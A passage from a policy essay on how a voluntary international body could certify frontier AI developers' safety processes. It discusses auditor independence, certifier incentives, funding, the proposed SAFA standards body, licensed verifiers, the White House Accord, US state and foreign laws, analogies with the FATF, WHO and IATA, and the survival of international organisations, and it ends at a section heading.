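### What an AI certifier could copy

A non-binding certifier could write most of these rules into its contracts. Larkfield would pay a fixed fee into a pool before knowing who would audit it, and the certifier would draw a firm by lot from a list of qualified ones. A second firm would repeat a fifth of the checks. If the first auditors covered up five missing logs, the second firm would have about a 67% chance of looking at at least one of them.

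The fee also has to cover the cost of the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at AAL-2, their "moderate" assurance level, costs at least $1 million. If a firm offered to do one for $200,000, the certifier should check what work the firm would leave out.

Repeat checks work best on questions that two competent people should answer the same way, such as whether an agent sent its logs on 3 March. Whether Larkfield's release test is hard enough is a question of judgement. For questions like that, the certifier could have two firms reach their conclusions separately and publish any disagreement. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical alternative to repeat checks, in which whoever employs the auditor secretly changes something to see whether the auditor reports it. The certifier could do this by switching off the logs of six agents with the help of one senior Larkfield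 employee.

Random assignment would be harder here than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Only a few firms can assess a frontier developer, and some already work for its competitors. Larkfield would also have to show its secrets to a firm it had not picked. The certifier could let Larkfield reject a firm by naming a specific conflict of interest, and publish how often Larkfield did so.

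Other features of the experiment depended on the regulator. The law required the plants to submit audits, although about 30% failed to do so in each year of the experiment. The regulator could also punish plants severely, and in the year before the study it had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten. Plants therefore had good reason to reduce pollution once the regulator was likely to learn about it. Larkfield would face only bad publicity, and it could leave the scheme if it disliked its assigned auditor. The certifier should therefore announce any withdrawal that follows an assignment.

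The improvement in auditors' honesty is thus more likely to carry over to AI than the improvement in the plants' behaviour.

### Why a certifier may reveal very little

Even if Larkfield could not choose its auditor, the certifier would still have its own financial interests. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that learns each seller's quality and decides how much to tell buyers. Under certain conditions, a monopoly certifier makes the most money by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard.

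The model assumes a single certifier that follows its published rules and never lies. In the model, sellers know their own quality and can no longer change it. Buyers don't know the sellers' quality, but they understand how the scheme works and draw sensible conclusions from it.

Suppose three developers differ in safety: one is poor, one average and one excellent. If customers knew which was which, they would pay the poor one nothing extra for its safety, the average one $50 million and the excellent one $100 million. The certifier charges each of them $49 million and sets a standard so low that all three pass. Customers learn nothing from the certificates about which developer is safer, so they pay each certified developer the average, $50 million. They assume that any developer without a certificate is the poor one and pay it nothing extra. Each developer therefore gains $1 million by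 getting certified, and the certifier collects $147 million.

If the certifier charged the same $49 million fee but published each developer's exact quality, the poor developer would stay away because it would be paying to reveal its weakness. The certifier would collect only $98 million from the other two. A fee above $50 million would also drive out the average developer and bring in at most $75 million from the excellent one.

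The excellent developer loses most under the vague certificate, but it still buys one because customers would otherwise assume it was the worst developer. Something similar could happen with frontier AI if every serious company were expected to have a certificate.

In practice, certifiers often publish little. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that give pass-or-fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically treat exact test results as confidential. The voluntary US Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the appliance's expected energy consumption and cost.

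The assumption that quality is fixed doesn't suit AI developers, which can improve their procedures. According to *Opacity and honest certification* (2013), a certifier has to reveal some information when sellers choose their quality, because sellers would otherwise have no incentive to invest in it. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001) finds that a certifier then raises quality, though not to the level that sellers would choose if buyers were fully informed. Lizzeri's result therefore identifies a risk in the certifier's incentives but doesn't predict what the certifier will do. To reduce that risk, the mandate should fix what every certificate discloses, including the exceptions found, so that the certifier cannot sell vague certificates.

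Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Competition had the opposite effect in Gujarat, where dozens of firms competed and many of them sold false reports. The results differ because the certifiers in Lizzeri's model cannot lie, so they can compete only on price and on how much they reveal. Competition among AI assessors is likely to help only if somebody regularly checks their work.

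### Other sources of money

Developers can easily afford a pool. Ten AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, with 20% more for repeat checks, would cost $12 million. Split equally among ten developers, that is $1.2 million each, or 0.04% of the budget of a developer that spends $3 billion a year on AI. Control of the money is the larger problem, because with only ten contributors, one could put pressure on the pool by threatening to leave.

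| Source | Main attraction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on developers | Enough money, from the companies that create the risk | Large contributors gain influence over the criteria |
| States | No product to sell | Governments may protect their own companies or restrict what assessors publish |
| Philanthropy | Can start quickly and pay for unpopular findings | Donors may own shares in AI companies or favour certain risks |
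| Insurers | Lose money if an assessment is too generous | Care mainly about the losses they cover |
| Users | Want accurate information before they buy | Few will pay for a certificate that everyone can read |

Insurers have a financial reason to choose strict assessors, because they would have to pay for some of the damage if a lenient one overlooked a danger. But a policy that pays out at most $500 million gives the insurer no financial reason to distinguish between a $1 billion accident and a far worse one. An insurer may also keep what it learns to itself so that it can price its policies better than its rivals. Insurers could sensibly use a certificate to set premiums without controlling the body that issues it.

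Users have less reason to pay for a public certificate than for a private assessment, because the certificate also helps those who did not pay. A bank that subscribes to a private assessment can keep it from its competitors. Large customers could still contribute to public certification through a small charge on their contracts with developers.

Nguyen and colleagues propose splitting the funding by task. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the criteria, while developers would pay for testing tools that all evaluators could use. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. Developers would commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

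That is a good plan for an international certifier too. In addition, states or philanthropists should pay for the repeat checks, because the people checking the auditors should not depend on the same developers. This arrangement leaves open how the certifier would replace a funder that left, which matters for its survival.

### Rules for the assessors

The prospect of a future salary can also influence an auditor. An evaluator who hopes to join Larkfield next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it, whoever pays for the audit. A cooling-off rule would bar people from working for a developer for perhaps a year after assessing it. This would be a burden in a field with so few experts, and some would refuse the job. Nguyen and colleagues recommend stable careers for evaluators alongside conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluation becomes a long-term profession rather than a step towards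 a job at a developer.

A cheaper safeguard is for assessors to disclose their shareholdings, past employers, consulting work and close relatives at AI companies. But disclosure leaves readers to decide how much a conflict matters. The certifier should bar serious conflicts, such as owning a developer's shares, and disclose the rest.

An overseer can check whether auditors obey such rules. After accounting scandals in the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 placed the auditors of public companies under a private, nonprofit board that decides who may audit, investigates firms and fines them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, however. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the reform failed.

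The law gives that board its power to investigate and fine. Without such a law, an overseer of AI auditors could still remove a firm from the list of approved auditors, which would be a serious threat if the firm earned much of its income from the scheme. The overseer would also have to use that power. Gujarat's regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, but false reports were still routine.

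### The industry's own standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under SEC supervision.

Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would fund the body, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, according to the South African news site TechCentral. Industry, government and the open-source community would hold the other seats. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could also slow the industry if needed.

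The proposal deals mainly with models, but it also covers developers' practices. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* reports that the body would encourage frontier developers to publish technical details, maintain good internal security, vet key staff and fund safety research properly. A certifier could check all of these.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation.

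The White House considered a version of the plan but did not adopt it, telling Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry first. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the organisation by the end of the year or early in 2027. They have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

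According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would set rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release and define what developers' voluntary commitments require in practice. It would also set qualifications for independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the companies had not set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

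As of 5 December, there was no public sign that SAFA had launched. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, which gives him more time to promote such ideas. At the start of December, OpenAI and Anthropic again called for common industry standards. But in El Balad's *أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك" تدعوان إلى وضع ضوابط لتطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough and that only a law can make every company comply.

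Supporters of the industry route can point to its speed. Three companies can sign an agreement in months, while Congress may take years. Hassabis thinks AI that matches human abilities is probably only a few years away. Developers can also pay for the work, and they employ many of the people who understand frontier models. Some members of SAFA's working group think the US government's own testing centre lacks the resources to examine these models thoroughly. Published tests would give developers more predictable rules than they had in June, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

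Critics doubt that a voluntary body would change much. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, as saying that comparable international financial bodies worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. If compliance is voluntary, he said, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". Li reports fears that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers, who may have little say in its standards. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to be reluctant to let an American body funded by its own industry set international standards.

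The most serious weakness is probably that SAFA would copy FINRA's self-regulation without its government oversight. The SEC oversees FINRA, whose board must have more public members than industry members. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues note concerns that new conflicts of interest among the public members can gradually pull the board away from the public's priorities.

Its members would have some reason to watch one another, since Google would not want OpenAI to get an easier audit. But rivalry offers little protection when they share a weakness. If none of the three could reliably monitor its agents, all of them would benefit from a standard that required monitoring but did not require it to be reliable. SAFA would also decide who qualifies as an auditor, so developers could collectively favour lenient firms even if none of them chose its own auditor.

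The field is so small that the people involved will often have several roles. The reported candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. According to Li's article, the working group had not formally approached everyone on its list. Both Barnes and Christiano would bring valuable expertise, but METR assesses OpenAI and Anthropic, so Barnes should have no part in deciding whether METR qualifies as an auditor, and Christiano should stay out of decisions about OpenAI.

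An international certifier could still use SAFA's work. For example, a common format for incident reports would help any auditor, no matter who wrote the format. But the certifier should set its own minimum criteria and choose its own auditors.

### Verifiers licensed by governments

Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes another model, in which a government decides which safety outcomes it wants and licenses competing private organisations to verify them. It calls these assessors independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers might take part to gain customers, insurance or some protection from lawsuits. Fathom is a nonprofit that campaigns for this approach and takes no money from AI companies.

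The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House on 23 July 2026, would write a version of this into federal law. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentary site amuse on X, large developers would undergo yearly audits of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the framework, if followed, keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when the company uses its models internally.

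Under the bill, the Department of Commerce would license the IVOs, and Congress's audit office would review the market every year for independence, capacity and barriers to entry. The bill also sets conflict-of-interest rules for the verifiers, according to PolicyRisk. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the independent assessments but has not endorsed the whole bill. Representative Josh Gottheimer would rather have the government review the most advanced models itself.

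| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The regulator, in theory |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, by lot | A central pool | Independent colleges repeat 20% of readings |
| Hassabis's proposal | The standards body runs the assessment | Frontier developers | The US government |
| SAFA | Undecided; SAFA would set auditors' qualifications | Not announced | No government overseer |
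| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | The Department of Commerce, through licensing |

A licensed verifier risks losing its licence as well as its clients. Fathom argues that competing IVOs will improve their methods and that the government can revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice. The threat of revocation is weaker for catastrophic risks, because a careless verifier could work for years before a disaster exposed it. Low demand is another problem, since participants at Fathom's February 2026 workshop thought developers did not yet want enough independent assessments to sustain a large market.

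Gujarat's old system should also worry supporters of IVOs. Its private auditors competed for work, needed a government licence and could be removed, and the companies they audited chose and paid them. The FRONTIER Act has all of these features. Its conflict-of-interest rules may help, but regular repeat checks would do more to show which verifiers deserve their licences.

An international certifier could accept an IVO's evidence to spare Larkfield a second full audit. Before doing so, it should choose a firm to repeat a sample of the checks, and pay that firm with money that did not come from Larkfield. It should also make its own decision about the certificate. A US government licence might mean less to a customer in Nairobi or Jakarta than to one in Washington, so the certifier could publish the results of its repeat checks for IVOs from every country to help customers compare the IVOs.

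## Why would developers submit to a body that cannot compel them?

Random assignment, repeat checks and a pooled fee constrain only a developer that has applied for a certificate. Larkfield, the invented developer, could avoid them all by never applying. A certifier without binding powers therefore depends on other people to make its certificate worth having.

### Where the pressure comes from

Reputational pressure requires the least organisation. If the certifier announces that it has withdrawn Larkfield's certificate, journalists may write about it and some engineers may turn down jobs at the company. But none of them has promised to respond, and a popular product can survive a lot of bad press.

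Customers can apply more reliable pressure by requiring the certificate in their contracts. A careful developer may even welcome this, because one certificate that most buyers accept could replace dozens of slightly different questionnaires. But customers mainly care about their own risks. A bank wants to know whether Larkfield's agent will leak account data, and may have little interest in how Larkfield monitors the agents it uses for its own research.

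Governments are also customers. They can require a certificate for the AI systems they buy without passing a law that binds anyone else, and they have more reason than a bank to care about harm to the public. Such a requirement gives them no leverage over a developer that doesn't sell to them.

Insurers can charge uncertified developers more or refuse to cover them. Investors can ask about audits before they buy into a company. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* advises investors to ask follow-up questions if a company has no audit record, because the lack of one may affect the company's exposure to lawsuits.

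Liability rules could make a certificate valuable in those lawsuits, and California has considered several such rules. An early version of one bill gave developers civil immunity for harms caused by a model that a state-designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version written within weeks that offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume that a certified developer had been careful unless the other side proved otherwise. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 gives developers even less protection. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

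Immunity would have attracted far more developers, but it would also have made a lenient certifier extremely valuable to them and left people harmed by a certified model with nobody to sue. The final wording avoids both problems but gives developers a much smaller incentive.

Liability can also discourage developers from applying. Cooley (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that an audit report may show regulators where to look and become evidence in court. If Larkfield's auditors find that three of 200 agents sent no logs, a claimant's lawyers will want to use that finding. A certifier cannot prevent this, but a government could limit how regulators use what a developer discloses.

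### When silence counts against a developer

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument for why companies might disclose their quality without outside pressure.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost by getting a certificate. Outsiders know the range of scores but not which developer has which, so they treat a developer without a certificate as an average one, with a score of 60. The developers with 80 and 100 gain by proving their scores. Outsiders then realise that the remaining three average only 40, so the developer with 60 gets a certificate too. That leaves an average of 30, which gives the developer with 40 a reason to get one. Only the developer with 20 goes without a certificate, and everyone can work out its score.

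The argument weakens once disclosure has drawbacks for the developer. If getting a certificate is equivalent to losing 25 points, the developers with 100 and 80 still apply. The remaining three average 40, and the one with 60 would be left with only 35 if it applied, so it stays silent. Outsiders can no longer distinguish it from the developer with 20. For a frontier developer, the risks of exposing secrets and creating evidence for a lawsuit probably matter more than the fee. These risks also give a careless developer a respectable excuse for refusing.

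The public also has to notice when a developer has no certificate. Alan Mathios studied salad dressings sold in New York before and after US law required nutrition labels. All the low-fat dressings already had labels, but most of the fattier ones did not. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost sales, so some shoppers had evidently not realized that an unlabeled dressing was likely to be high in fat. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin similarly found in laboratory experiments that people were not suspicious enough of players who withheld a number. Many people will probably overlook an AI developer's missing certificate too.

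Competing certificates cause a different problem, because a developer that would fail a strict assessment can buy an easier one and display that logo instead. Outsiders then know hardly any more about the developer than if it had no certificate. Frontier developers can already display ISO/IEC 42001 certificates with very different scopes. Buyers would therefore have to name the certificate and assurance level they want, because a request for "independent certification" would let the developer choose.

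### Three schemes that changed behaviour

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the most powerful of the international bodies that work this way, is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. Officials from other countries check a government's laws against 40 recommendations on money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and rate how well those laws work in practice. A country with serious weaknesses normally gets about a year to improve before the FATF puts it on the "grey list" and monitors its progress on an agreed plan. The FATF asks governments to apply extra checks or countermeasures to countries on the "black list".

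An International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. However, it is hard to separate the effect of a listing from the effect of the problems that led to it, and an earlier study of blacklisting by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no general effect on international bank flows. Governments still act as if the lists matter. By early 2023 the FATF had publicly identified 98 countries and jurisdictions, and 72 of them had made the required reforms and left the process.

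The lists are effective because banks and their regulators act on them. A bank that handles payments from a listed country may have to do more checks under its own country's law, and it may decide that the business is not worth the extra work. North Korea and Iran have had much less reason to respond, because sanctions had already cut them off from much of the banking system.

The FATF's record also shows that countries can improve their procedures faster than their results. Its 2022 review found that satisfactory compliance with the 40 recommendations had risen from 36% in 2012 to 76%, but that many countries were still poor at using their new laws.

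The World Health Organization (WHO) has prequalified medicines since 2001, starting with treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. A manufacturer applies voluntarily. WHO's assessors review data on the medicine's quality, safety and effectiveness, and inspectors visit the factory and, where necessary, the laboratory that ran the trials. If the product fails, WHO leaves it off a public list, or removes it if it is already listed.

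In 2004 WHO removed two HIV medicines made by the Indian company Cipla and three made by its competitor Ranbaxy from its list of prequalified medicines, after inspectors found problems at laboratories that had tested them. Ranbaxy then withdrew its other HIV medicines from the list. The list mattered to Ranbaxy because the Global Fund and UN agencies, which buy medicines for millions of people, use it to decide which ones are acceptable. A 2019 assessment for WHO estimated that prequalification gives manufacturers access to a market worth about $3.5 billion a year.

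When WHO tested antimalarials on sale in six African countries, about 28% of the 267 samples failed, compared with a few per cent of the prequalified ones. Prequalification does not explain the whole difference, because good manufacturers are more likely to apply, but a clinic would still be right to rely on the list when choosing between medicines.

The airline industry's scheme is the closest of these to process certification. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body, launched its Operational Safety Audit in 2003. Auditors check whether an airline's procedures for flying, maintenance, cabin safety and other work meet hundreds of standards, and whether staff follow those procedures. The airline must correct any failings within 12 months to join a public registry, and must pass further audits to stay on it.

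IATA requires its members to be on its safety audit registry, so an airline that drops off can lose its membership. Much of the pressure comes from other airlines, which sell seats on one another's flights and want to know that their partners are safe. A shared audit spares each airline from inspecting every partner itself. US regulators also accept the audit when American airlines vet foreign partners.

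According to IATA, registered airlines had 0.92 accidents per million flights in 2024, about 46% fewer than the 1.70 for other airlines. But IATA has an interest in the result, and unregistered airlines often fly different aircraft and use less well-equipped airports. Registration is a reasonable sign of a safer airline, but the two rates don't show how many accidents the audit prevented.

In each case, the pressure came from somebody who controlled something the assessed party badly wanted: access to banks, a donor's contract or a partner's passengers. An AI certifier would need similar allies before it had much influence. Of the three bodies, only the FATF can give a damaging verdict on a party that never asked to be assessed, partly because a country's laws are public, unlike Larkfield's logs.

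### The White House Accord

The US government has created demand for outside auditors without creating a legal duty to hire them. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI.

The two-page document describes four layers of oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems get fixed. Trump called the accord morally binding.

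It contained no dates until the companies met officials on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed. By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

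The accord also has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. This is an especially awkward case of the problem of competing certificates, because each company will be able to say truthfully that it has an external auditor, however little that auditor examines.

An international certifier could still use the accord. The signatories need auditors, and nothing obvious prevents one of them from choosing a firm that works to the certifier's criteria. But the accord lacks an organization like the Global Fund that could withhold a contract from a company whose auditor reports a failure. The US government could do this if its departments bought models only from companies with a satisfactory audit.

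### Would any law accept the certificate?

As of early December 2026, none of the main existing or proposed rules would automatically accept an international certificate of a frontier developer's processes, though some leave more room for recognizing one than others.

| Jurisdiction | Audit or evaluation duty | Status | Room for an international certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers must evaluate the most capable general-purpose models; a voluntary code adds outside evaluators | In force | Could support a developer's case, but gives no presumption of compliance |
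| California | Audits are voluntary | Law signed; rules for auditors due in 2027 | State must try to accept similar audits |
| Illinois | Yearly independent audit of compliance | Law signed; audits start in 2028 | No express route; one auditor could do both jobs |
| Australia | Developers would have to allow independent evaluation | Government proposal without draft legislation | A parliamentary committee suggests using the network of AI safety institutes |

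The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not require it to hire an outside auditor, but a code of practice published in July 2025, which Meta refused to sign, commits signatories to using independent external evaluators. The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

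A developer that follows official European standards is presumed to comply with the EU AI Act, but following an international body's own criteria would not create that presumption. The Act lets assessment bodies from outside the EU certify high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but this procedure doesn't cover general-purpose models. A certifier of frontier developers would therefore probably have to persuade Europe's standards committees to adopt some of its criteria.

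Illinois has the firmest audit requirement. Its law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ operations. From January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow the law's rules on safety frameworks. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the developer must publish the report but may redact it, and that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeated ones.

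Those penalties are small for a company of this size, yet OpenAI endorsed the law. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the company also published a governance framework designed to match the laws of Illinois, California and New York. Large developers seem willing to accept an audit when the rule applies to their competitors too.

The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final law, lets a developer comply by meeting equivalent federal rules that the state has designated. It does not mention international rules, but it requires the auditor to describe the developer's internal controls, any material departures from the rules, and the methods and evidence used. A certifier would want most of the same information about Larkfield. If Larkfield hired the firm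 the certifier had drawn by lot, one visit could produce both an Illinois audit report and the evidence for an international certificate.

California's law comes closest to recognising outside certificates. The state will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), but no developer has to hire one. The state agency must, "to the extent practicable", let audits for substantially similar requirements count under the scheme. Mondaq expects work done for ISO/IEC 42001 to qualify in part, once someone has checked what it leaves out. An international certificate might get the same treatment. From 2029, however, a separate law will require anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state.

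The scheme may not stay voluntary for long. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports on an expert panel's November recommendations. The panel wants mandatory testing by licensed auditors, asks the state to consider assigning the auditors itself, and wants the state to refer to international standards when it writes its own. If the legislature agrees, California could refer to criteria that a certifier had already published.

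Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would legislate for independent evaluation of frontier models, with a new regulator and significant penalties. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the government has not yet explained what an evaluation must involve or which companies it would cover. The firm's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has since said it wants evaluators with "employee-like access", and suggests that developers training models overseas could meet the requirements through the network of AI safety institutes and related organisations.

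That is a sensible solution for a country with a large AI market but little frontier development, and it would also suit many other countries. The phrase "related organisations" might one day include an international certifier, but the committee's recommendations don't bind the government, and the institutes in the network currently test models rather than certify companies.

### The developers that stay away

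Even with several of these incentives in place, the developers most in need of an audit have the strongest reason to avoid one. Suppose Larkfield would pay $1.2 million for its audit and sees a one-in-five chance of a finding that costs it $30 million in lost business. Its expected cost is $7.2 million, so it should apply if a government contract worth $10 million in profit requires the certificate. A careless competitor with a three-in-five chance of the same finding faces an expected cost of $19.2 million, so it will give up the contract rather than apply.

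The certifier can at least make refusals visible. It could publish a list of all frontier developers, including those that declined, with the date of each invitation and any reason the company gave. It could also review a refusing company's public documents, as long as it did not present this as an audit. Customers who might have overlooked a missing logo would then see that the company had refused, which addresses some of the inattention that Mathios found.

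Publicity would put little pressure on a developer that uses its best models only inside the company, or whose customers don't care about certification. Suppliers might have more influence over such a developer, particularly those that rent it computing power. Governments could require suppliers to use that influence, as in the proposals to restrict trade with uncertified countries and chip exports to them, but the certifier would then be relying on binding law. If nine of ten developers were certified, customers could choose among those nine more easily, but the world would still have no protection against the tenth.

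Chinese developers might refuse because they distrust a body that works closely with Western governments, and American developers because they expect their own government to object. But national rivalry does not always prevent such cooperation. The United States and China both belong to the FATF, Chinese airlines undergo IATA's audit, and Chinese manufacturers have sought WHO prequalification. All of them had foreign banks, partners or buyers to satisfy. A Chinese developer that wants to sell to hospitals in Brazil or ministries in Kenya would have a similar reason to seek certification if those buyers asked for it.

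The comparison is weaker for models with downloadable weights, which a hospital can run without signing a contract with the developer. Security is also an obstacle, since neither government is likely to let foreign auditors take logs out of the country. The certifier could use local auditors on the developer's premises and have a second local team repeat some of their checks. It would then have to tell readers that everyone who saw the evidence was subject to the same government.

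A different worry is that a voluntary scheme could attract developers and so delay laws that would bind every developer. Companies do sometimes act to head off regulation. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that US firms cut toxic emissions faster in states where the threat of stricter rules was greater. This suggests that voluntary efforts may weaken if the threat recedes.

AI policy shows signs of this. Trump has argued that AI companies should police themselves, and the accord gives that position some support. BSA, a software industry group, opposed California's bill on verification organisations partly because it considered a state framework premature while AI assurance was still developing. Opponents of legislation could also cite a new international certifier as a reason to wait.

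So far, the accord has not stopped other governments from acting. Australia announced its plans six weeks after the signing. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) shows that Newsom's office presented the November recommendations as a response to Washington leaving companies to police themselves. Legislators can also drop an audit requirement even when no voluntary scheme competes with it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that, to satisfy opponents, the legislature removed independent audits from its 2025 frontier AI bill, which would have required them from 2030. The effect on Congress is harder to judge, because several bills with mandatory audits were still pending in late November and might have stalled anyway.

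Voluntary audits can also give lawmakers evidence they would otherwise lack. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes California's existing frontier law as a way to learn about risks before deciding on stricter rules. A certifier could publish what its audits cost, how often companies failed and which requirements proved impossible to check. That would make it harder for developers to argue that mandatory audits are unworkable. Its contracts could also forbid certified companies to cite the certificate as a reason to oppose mandatory audits, and require any company that did so to surrender it.

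## How can such a body be kept going, and how should it end?

A voluntary certifier can give lawmakers useful evidence only if it lasts several years, and in that time it will probably annoy some of the companies that pay for it. It also has to stay competent, because customers would be better off if it closed than if it kept issuing certificates after its auditors had fallen behind the technology.

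### How often international organisations die

International organisations die more often than scholars of international relations have generally assumed. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that 218 (39%) of the 561 that governments founded between 1815 and 2005 had ceased to exist by 2015. It counted only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) cites a similar figure from another dataset, 200 out of 534 (37%).

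The organisations that ceased to exist had lasted 23 years on average, and 22% of them ended in their first decade. That average leaves out the 343 organisations that still existed, so it isn't the life expectancy of a new one.

Most of these organisations ended because their members decided they should. Successors replaced 61, members dissolved 58, and 40 merged with another organisation or became part of one. Another 48 are counted as ended because they showed no sign of activity for more than ten years. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired, so there is little evidence about how well a fixed end date works.

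Organisations with worldwide membership were much more likely to survive than regional ones. Technical and scientific organisations also survived more often than economic ones, and those that ended were more likely to merge or be replaced by a successor. Organisations with many members also survived more often, although this may be because successful organisations attract more members.

This is fairly encouraging for a technical certifier with members on several continents. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied only organisations whose main members are states. A small foundation that depends on ten companies could be much more fragile.

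### Organisations that survive without working

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured something closer to usefulness for 70 economic organisations that aimed to promote free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. An organisation counted as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as expected from their size, distance and other basic features. It counted as a "zombie" if it was still active but trade fell short, and as dead if it was inactive.

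Across the whole period, about 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead, so those that had stopped being useful were much more likely to linger than to disappear.

Trade is a crude measure, because an organisation has only limited influence over it and may do good work in other areas. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade but became an important peacekeeper. In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) adds that stagnation is not always failure, because an organisation that keeps meeting can preserve its legal authority and expertise until the political situation changes. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, stopped holding full meetings in 1994 and resumed in 2012.

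A certifier has less excuse for waiting than a forum does, because people rely on a certificate for as long as it remains in force, whereas a dormant forum misleads hardly anybody. A zombie certifier might look active to outsiders because it renews every certificate on time, even though its criteria no longer fit the technology.

### What keeps a certifier useful

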